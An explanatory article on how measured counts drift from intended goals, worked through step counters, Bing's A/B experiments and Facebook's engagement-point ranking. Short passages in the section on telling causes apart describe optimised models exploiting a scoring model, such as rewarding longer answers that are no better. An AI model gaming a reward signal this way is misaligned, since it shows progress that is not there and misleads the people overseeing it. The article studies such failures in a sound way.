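# Counting objectives in deployed AI systems and how measured counts drift from the quantity intended

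## What a counting objective is and how a count goes wrong

A counting objective is a goal stated as raising a count, lowering it or keeping it under a limit. The number may be a plain tally, a rate, or a sum that gives some events more weight than others. Search engine companies use logged queries and clicks, salmon farms use the number of parasites on their fish, and developers of coding software use the number of tests a program passes. Counts are popular because they take little time or money to collect and let people compare results without first agreeing on what relevance, health or good work means. But the device or procedure that produces a count makes mistakes, and even an accurate count can measure something other than what was intended.

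Step counting is a simple example that has all the parts. In 2018 Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, in southern China, announced that its students would have to reach at least 10,000 steps a day on WeRun, the step counter inside the messaging app WeChat, according to Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap*. That requirement is a counting objective. The detector is whatever or whoever decides that an event counts, here a phone's motion sensor and the software that separates steps from other jolts. The intended quantity is what the people who set the objective wanted to change, presumably the students' fitness. The policy is the rule, trained model, firm or person whose choices affect the count, here the student carrying the phone.

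A reference count is a slower, more careful measurement used to check the detector. For steps, this can simply be a person watching and clicking a counter. Özel, Yakşi and colleagues (2026), in *Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor*, had a physiotherapist follow walkers with a hand-held tally counter and compared the tally with what the walkers' devices recorded.

### The expected count

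Suppose that *M* things happen that the detector might count. These are the opportunities, and for a step counter each jolt of the sensor is one. *N* of them are true events, real steps by the wearer, and the remaining *M* − *N* are something else, such as a bumpy bus ride. The detector counts a share *r* of the true events. This share is its recall, and it contributes *rN* to the count on average. The detector also counts a share *f* of the non-events, its false-positive rate, which contributes *f*(*M* − *N*). The expected count *C* is the sum:

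$$C = rN + f(M - N)$$

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the law of total probability. The share of people who test positive equals the test's sensitivity (the medical word for recall) times the share who have the disease, plus the false-positive rate times the share who do not. Multiplying both sides by the number of people tested gives *C*. In machine learning, the raw tally is called "Classify and Count", and *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) uses the same terms to show that it is rarely unbiased.

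Suppose a detector with a recall *r* of 0.9 and a false-positive rate *f* of 0.02 examines *M* = 1,000 opportunities, of which *N* = 100 are true events. It counts 90 of the true events and 18 of the 900 non-events, so its count *C* is 108. The count is only eight too high because the 10 missed events offset some of the 18 false positives. The errors cancel exactly only when (1 − *r*)*N* equals *f*(*M* − *N*), which at these rates happens with about 167 true events. The detector overcounts when there are fewer true events than that and undercounts when there are more. With 10 true events, *C* would be about 29, nearly three times the true number, and with 300 it would be 284. So a detector that looks accurate where events are common can be badly wrong where they are rare, even if its error rates stay the same.

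A biased count can still work as an objective, because an objective strictly needs only to move in the right direction. With *M*, *r* and *f* fixed, turning one non-event into a true event raises *C* by *r* − *f*, or 0.88 in the example. The count stops working when *r* equals *f*, because the share of positives is then the same whatever the true prevalence, as Edwards and colleagues point out. When *r* and *f* differ, anyone who knows both can also solve the equation for *N*.

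This reassurance depends on the error rates staying constant. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states that the standard correction assumes a classifier's true- and false-positive rates are the same on new data as on the data used to estimate them. In a deployed system these rates often change, and the policy is one possible cause.

### What happens when the terms move

Writing π for the policy, every term on the right can depend on it:

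$$C(\pi) = r(\pi)\,N(\pi) + f(\pi)\,[M(\pi) - N(\pi)]$$

The people who set the objective hoped to change *N*(π), but the objective equally rewards changes in the count that come from the other terms. At the starting values, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point adds nine to the count, about as much as turning ten non-events into true events. A policy optimised to raise *C* will tend to change whichever term is easier to change. Where the objective is to keep the count under a limit, the incentive is reversed, and a detector that misses events makes the limit easier to meet.

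The table changes one term at a time and leaves the true events at 100 throughout.

| Change | *M* | *r* | *f* | True events counted | Non-events counted | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Recall falls | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Opportunities double | 2,000 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 90 | 38 | 128 |
| False-positive rate rises | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 90 | 90 | 180 |

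Somebody who sees only the last column can't tell that the number of true events hasn't changed. The original detector would also produce a count of 68 if true events had fallen to about 55, and a count of 180 if they had risen to about 182. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the starting count of 108 has a standard deviation of about five, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

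### Four causes

Detector error is miscounting that occurs under the conditions the detector was built for. The 10 missed events and 18 false ones in the table's top row are detector error. Özel and colleagues measured it in 42 adults aged 51 to 80 who wore an Apple Watch on the wrist. In a six-minute walk without a walking aid, the watch recorded 634 steps on average and the physiotherapist counted 622, an error of 1.9%. Averages like this make a detector look more accurate than it is. On a treadmill at 3.22 km/h, the watch's mean error was only −0.1%, but its counts for individual walkers ranged from 0 to 595, while the hand tallies ranged from 185 to 303.

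Distribution shift is a change in conditions, not caused by the policy, that alters recall or the false-positive rate. When the same people pushed a rolling walker, the watch recorded an average of 398 steps against a true 626, a shortfall of 36.4%. This is probably because a wrist-worn counter relies on arm swing, and hands on a walker's handles hardly swing. They also wore a soft knee brace, but it is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because they wore it while pushing an oxygen trolley too, and there the watch was off by only 0.1%. A detector that works under one change of conditions may fail under another. A pedometer worn at the waist overcounted by only 4.3% with the rolling walker, but it missed 44.8% of steps at the slowest treadmill speed, where the watch missed 16.3%.

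Ecologists face this problem when they survey wildlife. According to *Repeatability of wildlife surveys for estimating abundance*, a change in how easily observers can detect animals alters the number counted, regardless of whether the population has changed. Comparing raw counts between places assumes that animals are equally easy to detect in each place, an assumption that commonly fails for amphibians, according to *Spatial Variation in Abundance Parameters of a Federally Threatened Groundwater Salamander*.

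Policy influence is a change that the policy itself causes in the detector's errors or in what reaches the detector. Wieczner (2016), in *Fitbit Users Are Finding Creative Ways to Cheat*, relays accounts of people attaching step trackers to hamster wheels, power tools, ceiling fans and dogs to win office fitness contests. A dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. For 20 to 60 yuan ($3 to $9, according to Sixth Tone), the Chinese students could buy a cradle that swings a phone and generates 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. One leading seller had closed more than 25,000 sales in 30 days. The cradle raises two terms of the equation because it adds opportunities that are not steps and that the detector is unusually likely to accept.

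Who caused a change therefore matters as much as which term changed. In the table row where opportunities double, the 20 additional counts are policy influence if the policy brought in the extra non-events. If the extra non-events came from outside, say because the students' bus now takes a rougher road, neither error rate has changed, and the 20 counts come from the same detector error applied to more non-events. The fall in recall could likewise come from a change of conditions, such as a doctor prescribing a walker, or from somebody influencing the detector by keeping a hand still on purpose to get a low reading.

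Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that alter what they predict, makes a similar distinction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a lender's credit model that leads customers to rearrange their finances to suit it. Researchers in this field call both kinds of change "distribution shift". The shift is endogenous if the deployed model caused it and exogenous if something else did. In a medical example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an ageing population changes a hospital's data from outside, while a high-risk prediction that triggers preventive treatment changes the data from within. Both can happen at once, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) observes, so a single count can be wrong for both reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models them together, with a weight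 between 0 and 1 for how much of the shift comes from outside.

The proxy gap is the difference between *N* and the intended quantity. It can exist even when the detector is perfect, with a recall of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, so that *C* equals *N*. *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* reports a randomised trial of 800 employees at 13 organisations in Singapore. One group got a Fitbit, others got a Fitbit plus cash or charity donations tied to weekly steps, and a control group got neither. At six months, the cash group did 29 more minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week than the control group. The researchers measured this with a separate sealed accelerometer, so steps faked on the Fitbit are an unlikely explanation. Fortune (2016) put the cash group's gain at 570 steps a day. Weight, blood pressure and the other health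 outcomes did not improve in any group at six or twelve months.

The trial shows only that the extra activity achieved with cash payments came without the intended improvements in measured health. It doesn't show that walking is useless, because an extra 570 steps is a modest change, and a year may be too short for a change that size to affect blood pressure.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known general statement about measures under pressure is Goodhart's law. It comes from a paper that Charles Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976 and lists it as containing the first reference to the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes a statement of the law in which a statistical pattern is likely to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Goodhart was writing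 about monetary policy in the United Kingdom. In the account that McIntyre (2000) cites, the pattern collapsed there because financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset, which is policy influence in the sense above. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997, following an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin.

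Strathern's sentence is too strong if it means every measure and every target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes earlier formal work in which the law holds or fails depending on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the discrepancy between goal and measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the pattern. When extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy, a very high score is mostly a sign of real success, and selecting for high scores keeps working. As extreme discrepancies become more common, selection first stops helping and then does harm. In the worked example, the result depends heavily on whether the policy can find many non-events that fool the detector or only a few.

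*Embedded Agency* also lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The measure may correlate imperfectly with the goal; optimization may push into a range where the correlation no longer holds; the measure and the goal may share a cause, so that raising the measure does not advance the goal; or someone may manipulate the measure. This list sorts failures by how selection breaks the correlation, while detector error, distribution shift, policy influence and the proxy gap sort them by where they enter the measurement, which is more useful for deciding what to repair.

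### Telling the causes apart

Three comparisons with a reference count can show why a count is wrong. The simplest compares the detector's count with the reference under design conditions, when nobody has anything to gain from the result. Any disagreement is then detector error. The check should go event by event where possible, because misses and false counts can cancel out in the totals. It also requires a written statement of the design conditions. For example, the watch's 36.4% shortfall with rolling walkers is detector error if the manufacturer sells the watch for use with them, and distribution shift otherwise.

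An evaluator can detect distribution shift by changing the conditions, keeping the policy fixed and repeating the comparison. Any disagreement beyond the original error comes from the new conditions. In the walking study, the same 42 people took the same six-minute test with and without walking aids, in random order, and were not competing. Isolating the effect of conditions is harder in deployed systems because the policy and conditions usually change together. Running an old, frozen version of the policy under the new conditions partly solves this problem.

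Detecting policy influence requires a reference count on the output of a policy that has already been optimized on the detector's count. Agreement between the two counts before optimization does not show that they will agree afterward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows formally that a positive correlation between measure and goal in some reference set of outcomes does not establish that the policy with the highest measure also has the highest goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a separate "gold" score to evaluate outputs optimized on a proxy, gives an example. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

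The comparison also needs a control: a second policy with the same starting point and the same amount of optimization, but optimized on the reference count. Optimization of any kind leads to behaviour that the detector has not processed before. For example, a student who trains honestly may take up running, which a counter built for walking may miscount. If the detector is just as wrong about the control's output, unfamiliar behaviour explains the error better than pursuit of the detector's count does. If the control fails to improve even on the reference count, the task may have been too hard. If the control makes real progress while the first policy raises only *C*, that is evidence that the first policy pursued the detector's count. *CriticHack* (2026) ran such controls for robots.

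A model can be trained on a detector's scores without learning to fool the detector. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which the detector was a judging model, and a small language model was rewarded with the score the judge gave each answer. The experimenters also logged whether each answer was correct, for 25,600 answers per run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. A second judge in the same experiments undervalued the answers by about twice as much. This was a limited test, because the model was small and trained for only 100 steps.

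None of these comparisons can expose a proxy gap, because they all take the reference count as the truth. Exposing one requires measuring the intended quantity itself, as the Singapore researchers did with scales and blood-pressure readings.

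## Bing: counting queries and clicks

Engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, test proposed changes with controlled experiments, also called A/B tests. They randomly split users into two groups, show the existing version to one (the control group) and the changed version to the other (the treatment group), and compare the logs for each. A holiday or a big news story affects both groups alike, so distribution shift is an unlikely explanation for a difference between them. But randomisation does not protect against a badly chosen count or a change that interferes with the logging. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe both problems from their work at Microsoft in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*.

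### The ranking bug

In one Bing experiment, a bug gave the treatment group very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. The bug was a big improvement by the two main long-term goals Bing's executives had at the time, query share and revenue per search. Many projects had incentives to raise both.

People who don't find what they want search again, which adds queries. When the ordinary results get worse, the ads next to them become relatively more useful, so people click on more ads too. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere. In one experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later the affected groups had still not fully returned to their earlier levels.

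Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. An experiment can measure only Bing's own queries, which are the product of three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters fix the number of users when they split the traffic, so that number can't show whether a change is good. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should usually fall, because a good search engine answers the question sooner. But queries per session can also fall because people give up, so Kohavi and colleagues want to minimize it only if users still complete their tasks.

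The total number of queries rises with the number of users, the number of sessions per user, or the number of queries per session. Suppose a typical user has five sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 10 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.4 and sessions down to 4.75, the total rises 14% to 11.4, even though people are using the search engine 5% less often.

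### Sessions per user as the objective

Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of Bing's "overall evaluation criterion", the measure used to decide whether a change goes live. They would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. Revenue remained a goal, as long as it didn't rise at the expense of sessions per user. The new objective is still a proxy, because someone who comes back an hour later because the first answer was wrong also adds a session.

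Its main cost is statistical. The width of the 95% confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation} / \text{mean}}{\sqrt{\text{number of users}}}$$

A longer experiment brings in more users, which narrows the confidence interval for most measures. The interval for sessions per user hardly narrows, because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean over time and offsets the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days, the interval's width relative to the mean changed by less than 10%. Experimenters therefore need more users per day, about four times as many to halve the interval. They still run tests for at least a week to cover differences between days of the week and in case an effect takes time to appear.

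The problem remained when *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presented a more sensitive alternative developed at Microsoft. Trained judges reviewed search sessions, including video recordings, and labelled them successful or unsuccessful. The researchers then trained models to predict these labels from clicks, scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries. A session's score is the share of its queries that the model predicts were successful.

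Clicks alone had become a poor measure of whether a search succeeded, partly because AI-generated answers can satisfy people on the results page. In a sample that deliberately included many difficult sessions, the judges rated 53.2% of queries without a click as successful and 6.5% of queries with a click as unsuccessful. Across about 4,000 experiments, the new score showed a statistically significant change about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did.

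A sensitive measure is useful only if it moves in the right direction, and *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports a trade-off between the two properties. Hwang and colleagues checked direction in 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly. The new score moved the same way in seven, showed no significant change in four and moved the opposite way in one. It agreed in six of the seven experiments on ranking or the presentation of results but in only one of the other five, so the case for using it for other kinds of experiment is weak. Microsoft uses it alongside the established measures.

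### Clicks that never reached the log

In the other case, code ran whenever a user clicked a search result. It slowed people down slightly, which normally makes them use a site less, yet the logs showed more clicks.

A click on a search result usually leads to another company's website, so the search engine's servers don't automatically receive a record of it. A script on the results page has to send one. DeltaX's *using sendbeacon api* (2017) describes the common method, in which the script requests an invisible one-pixel image from a logging server, with the details of the click in the image's address, and the server logs the request. If the browser cancels the page's unfinished requests as it leaves for the new site, the report may never arrive, and the click goes uncounted.

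In 2012 Chrome, Firefox and Safari aggressively cancelled the requests that reported clicks, and Safari sometimes lost more than 50% of them. Internet Explorer let them finish. A website could reduce the loss by making users wait on the page until the report got through. Until March 2010 several Microsoft sites waited up to two seconds, which delayed clicks by about 400 milliseconds on average. In *Tracking Users’ Clicks and Submits*, Kohavi, Messner and colleagues (2010) confirmed that longer waits generally save more reports, but found that Internet Explorer needed no wait.

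The new code had to store the destination in a cookie before the browser could move on, and this small delay gave the report more time to be sent. The click count rose because the log missed fewer clicks, not because people clicked more. Kohavi and colleagues don't give the size of the rise, so the example below uses invented numbers. Each group makes 10,000 real clicks, half of them in Internet Explorer.

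| Browser | Real clicks per group | Recall, control | Logged, control | Recall, treatment | Logged, treatment | Change in logged clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 5,000 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 0% |
| Others | 5,000 | 0.80 | 4,000 | 0.88 | 4,400 | +10% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 0.94 | 9,400 | +4.4% |

Comparing the rows can also expose the error, because a real improvement should appear in Internet Explorer too. Kohavi and colleagues advise suspicion when the whole gain comes from other browsers. When Microsoft's MSN home page began opening its Hotmail link in a new tab, most of the apparent rise in clicks outside Internet Explorer was an artefact, because the old page stayed open and could finish reporting the click. In a Bing experiment where clicking a related search updated the page without leaving it, clicks on related searches rose sharply,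 but total searches rose by less than those clicks implied.

Better logging would not have helped with the ranking bug, because users really did make the extra queries. The problem was a proxy gap, and the fix was to change the objective. In the click experiment, the treatment changed the detector's recall. This is policy influence, even though nobody was trying to cheat. A different objective built on the same click reports would have had the same error.

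The same thing happened later at Skype, Microsoft's calling service. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones. Measures of call success changed, although the experimenters had expected no effect on calls. The new method kept the app awake a few seconds longer, so it had more time to upload stored reports. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend measuring the loss rate of every event that users' devices report. The best way is to compare the reports with a reference count, the server's own record of the same events. If there is no such record, the device can number its reports so that gaps reveal losses.

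Browsers soon gained the built-in support for such reports that Kohavi and colleagues had hoped for. Grigorik (2013) wrote that Google's mobile search was starting to use a browser feature for reporting clicks, which saved 200 to 400 milliseconds per click. According to DeltaX, Chrome and Firefox began to ship another, the Beacon API, by the end of 2014. Fewer reports are now lost, but some still are. In *unload beacon reliability benchmarking strategies for minimal data loss*, the web performance company Speed Kit found that the best standard method delivered 91% of reports sent as a page closed, and an experimental Chrome feature delivered 98%. Microsoft has since retired Internet Explorer, so checking against a server's records now works better than comparing browsers.

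### Checks on the experiments

Kohavi and colleagues call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding faults. Both groups get the same version, so at the usual 95% confidence level only about 5% of comparisons should come out significant. A higher share points to a fault in the split or the statistics. At Bing these tests also exposed groups of users who still behaved differently because of an earlier experiment. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) applied a version of the test to a live experiment, comparing the two groups on eight measures from the week before it started. The researchers repeated this for each of nine days, making 72 comparisons, and judged the split to be sound. But an A/A test would have missed both the ranking bug and the lost clicks, because the treatment introduced both problems.

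Another check compares the number of users in each group with the planned split. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, every experiment on its platform must pass this check before anyone sees the results, and about 6% fail. In one experiment that failed the check, MSN had increased the number of images in a slide show from 12 to 16. Some users became so active that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them, which made engagement seem to fall. The result reversed after the team fixed the filter.

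This check finds missing users, but not missing clicks. A user with only half their clicks recorded still counts as one user. Equal numbers also don't guarantee that the groups contain similar people. In advertisers' A/B tests at Meta, the company's software helps decide who sees each ad. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) compared the traits of the users reached in each group. For ads aimed at conversions, such as purchases, 32% of the comparisons had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would give about 5%. Hwang and colleagues therefore check whether the data behind their success score are equally complete in both groups, and don't use the score when the treatment has changed how complete the data are.

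Alerts can catch results that are too good to be true. The system that Microsoft (2021) describes tests whether a measure has moved outside an allowed range, for instance 1% either way, and raises hundreds of alerts a year at Bing. A 30% jump in revenue would trigger an alert with that range. But engineers choose the range, and in Microsoft's example the alert on Bing's page click rate is triggered only by a fall of 5% or more, so it would not catch a rise caused by better logging. Each experiment has hundreds or thousands of measures, so false alarms are also a serious problem, and Microsoft applies a statistical correction to limit them.

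Bing's experimenters also repeat any experiment in which a key measure improves. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a gain with a p-value of 0.029 that disappeared when the team reran the test with twice the traffic. Repeating an experiment is a good way to check whether a gain was due to chance, but it doesn't help with click loss, because a delay that prevented click reports from being lost the first time would do so again.

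Guardrail metrics are measures that a change need not improve but must not seriously harm, such as page load time. Like other counts, they can be misleading. When MSN opened links in a new tab, the home page's average load time rose by 8.32%, although the page was no slower. Users no longer returned to it with the back button, and those quick reloads had lowered the average.

Many companies let a change pass a guardrail if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Alcain, Kang and colleagues point out that this rule is most lenient when the data are poorest. In an MSN experiment that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, a 0.5% change in page views would have mattered to the business, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more.

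Alcain and colleagues propose calculating the expected loss instead, which averages the possible harm over the plausible true effects and counts any benefit as zero. If the estimated effect is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. A change with a standard error of 1% then has an expected loss of 0.4%, and one with a standard error of 3% has an expected loss of 1.2%. Both would pass the usual rule. Under the paper's thresholds, a change goes to review at 0.3% and is blocked above 1%, so the first would be reviewed and the second blocked.

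The evidence for this rule is thin so far. In 17 past experiments, each judged by a version of the rule fitted to the other 16, it agreed with a committee of experts on all 14 changes they had approved and on two of the three they had stopped. A simpler rule based only on the probability of harm did equally well. The comparison also treats the committee's decisions as correct, so it can't show whether either rule prevents harm that the experts would have missed.

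Guardrails also limit AI agents that design and run experiments on recommender systems. In *AgentX* (2026), a guardrail blocks a change outright only if the deterioration is severe, and moderate warnings go to a human reviewer. *AutoLR* (2026) reports candidates that qualified on their main score but failed because they harmed a protected measure, though it has usable guardrail records for only part of one of its recommendation feeds.

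## Facebook: counting comments, reshares and reactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts people see when they open the site. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted product teams to shift from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Facebook had no record of whether an interaction was meaningful, so it counted comments, reshares, reactions and likes, gave each type a number of points and called the total MSI, after the new goal's initials.

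Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. They contain experiments, surveys, interviews and a lot of staff opinion, and these sources deserve different amounts of trust.

### What the company wanted

Zuckerberg said research had shown that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had argued a month earlier that close relationships matter greatly for health and happiness. Zuckerberg expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall, which would have counted as a failure under an objective like YouTube's watch time.

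In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. So Facebook wanted its users to be better off and more active, but a count of interactions measures activity far more directly than well-being.

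### How the points ranked a post

A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") or a reshare with no added text was worth five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment could qualify by containing about five different words. Accounts of the other weights differ. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, puts an RSVP to an event at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz list an RSVP at 30 and a reply to an invitation at five. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* lists an ordinary comment at 15. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

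According to Metz, staff settled the weights in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write. So the weights partly reflect what keeps people posting. The surveys had already turned up two problems: people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared.

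To rank a feed, Facebook had to use predictions, because nobody has yet responded to a post they haven't seen. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, who was head of News Feed, explained that the software would predict which posts a person might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. In simplified form, if *p* is the predicted chance of each type of interaction *k*, *w* its points and *m* the multiplier for closeness, the score is

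$$\text{score} = m\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The real score also used thousands of other signals. The table applies the documented weights to two posts from close friends, using invented probabilities and setting *m* to 1.

| Interaction | Points | Chance, holiday photo | Score, holiday photo | Chance, political link | Score, political link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
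| Emoji reaction | 5 | 0.05 ("love") | 0.25 | 0.06 ("angry") | 0.30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| Total | | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.65 |

The photo has about twice as many expected responses as the political link, but the link scores almost twice as high and appears first. Nearly three quarters of the link's score comes from comments, and a comment adds 30 points whether it thanks the friend or insults them. If the link had come from a fellow group member instead of a close friend, its score would have halved to about 0.83, and the photo would have ranked just above it.

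The ranking also included a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise in one person's feed because it would probably start an argument among people that person had never met.

### What the documents contain

The change encouraged interaction, at least for a while. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a research note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the measures that rose in 2018. By April 2018, however, relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and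 recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. These surveys are closer to the intended quantity than any count of comments, though Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages and mention no comparison group. One benefit was that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

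In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern across 13 other popular publishers and websites. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. These correlations show which posts the points were likely to reward, but not how many more people saw those posts because of the 2018 change.

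Most of the evidence that people changed what they posted is their own testimony. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a commercial reason to object, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

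In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. None of these accounts includes a count of actual posts. The security firm Constella Intelligence counted insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and found a 43% rise over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed.

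Some of the most quoted passages are opinions. One employee responded to the Spanish findings by writing that their mother had become polarized. Another claimed in December 2019 that Facebook knew what users wanted to see more of and ignored it for "business reasons". Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* relays a former employee's warning that outsiders easily misread the company's internal posts. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a presentation's claim that ranking encourages shallow friendships, which other employees disputed in the comments.

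Meta, as Facebook is now called, replied that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage. A spokeswoman made a better point to Metz when she said that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. If so, some of the harm probably began before 2018, and complaints that compare life before and after MSI overstate its effect. She also said that Facebook had tested the new scale three times before the launch, at various strengths, on some of its users.

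### The count or the posts

Nothing suggests that Facebook miscounted. When somebody wrote a furious comment, it recorded one comment. As with Bing's extra queries, the count was accurate but didn't measure what the company wanted, so at least part of the problem was a proxy gap. But the ranking also gave publishers and political parties a reason to write different posts, which is policy influence. To separate the two, we can ask whether engagement ranking would pick unwanted posts even if everybody went on posting as before.

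Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, come closest to answering that, using Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and at the same time the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the researchers collected both sets at once, a change in how people wrote can't explain a difference between them.

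The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, which was the subject of most complaints about Facebook.

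Replies may be a particularly bad guide to what users value. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in posts. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking amplified. Likes and reposts fitted people's stated values fairly well, but replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their stated values. X can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, which is close to Facebook's 30 to 1 for a significant comment. The data on individual behaviour cover only 961 engagements from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that the causal link still needs testing.

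According to a December 2019 Facebook report described by CBS News, people who comment to express dissatisfaction don't realize that the software treats the comment as meaningful engagement and shows them more of the same. In *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people to describe a recent interaction. The meaningful ones had an emotional, informational or practical impact, which a word count can't detect. The total also mostly reflects a few very active people. In a study summarized in The Week's *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, 3% of users produced 52% of the interactions.

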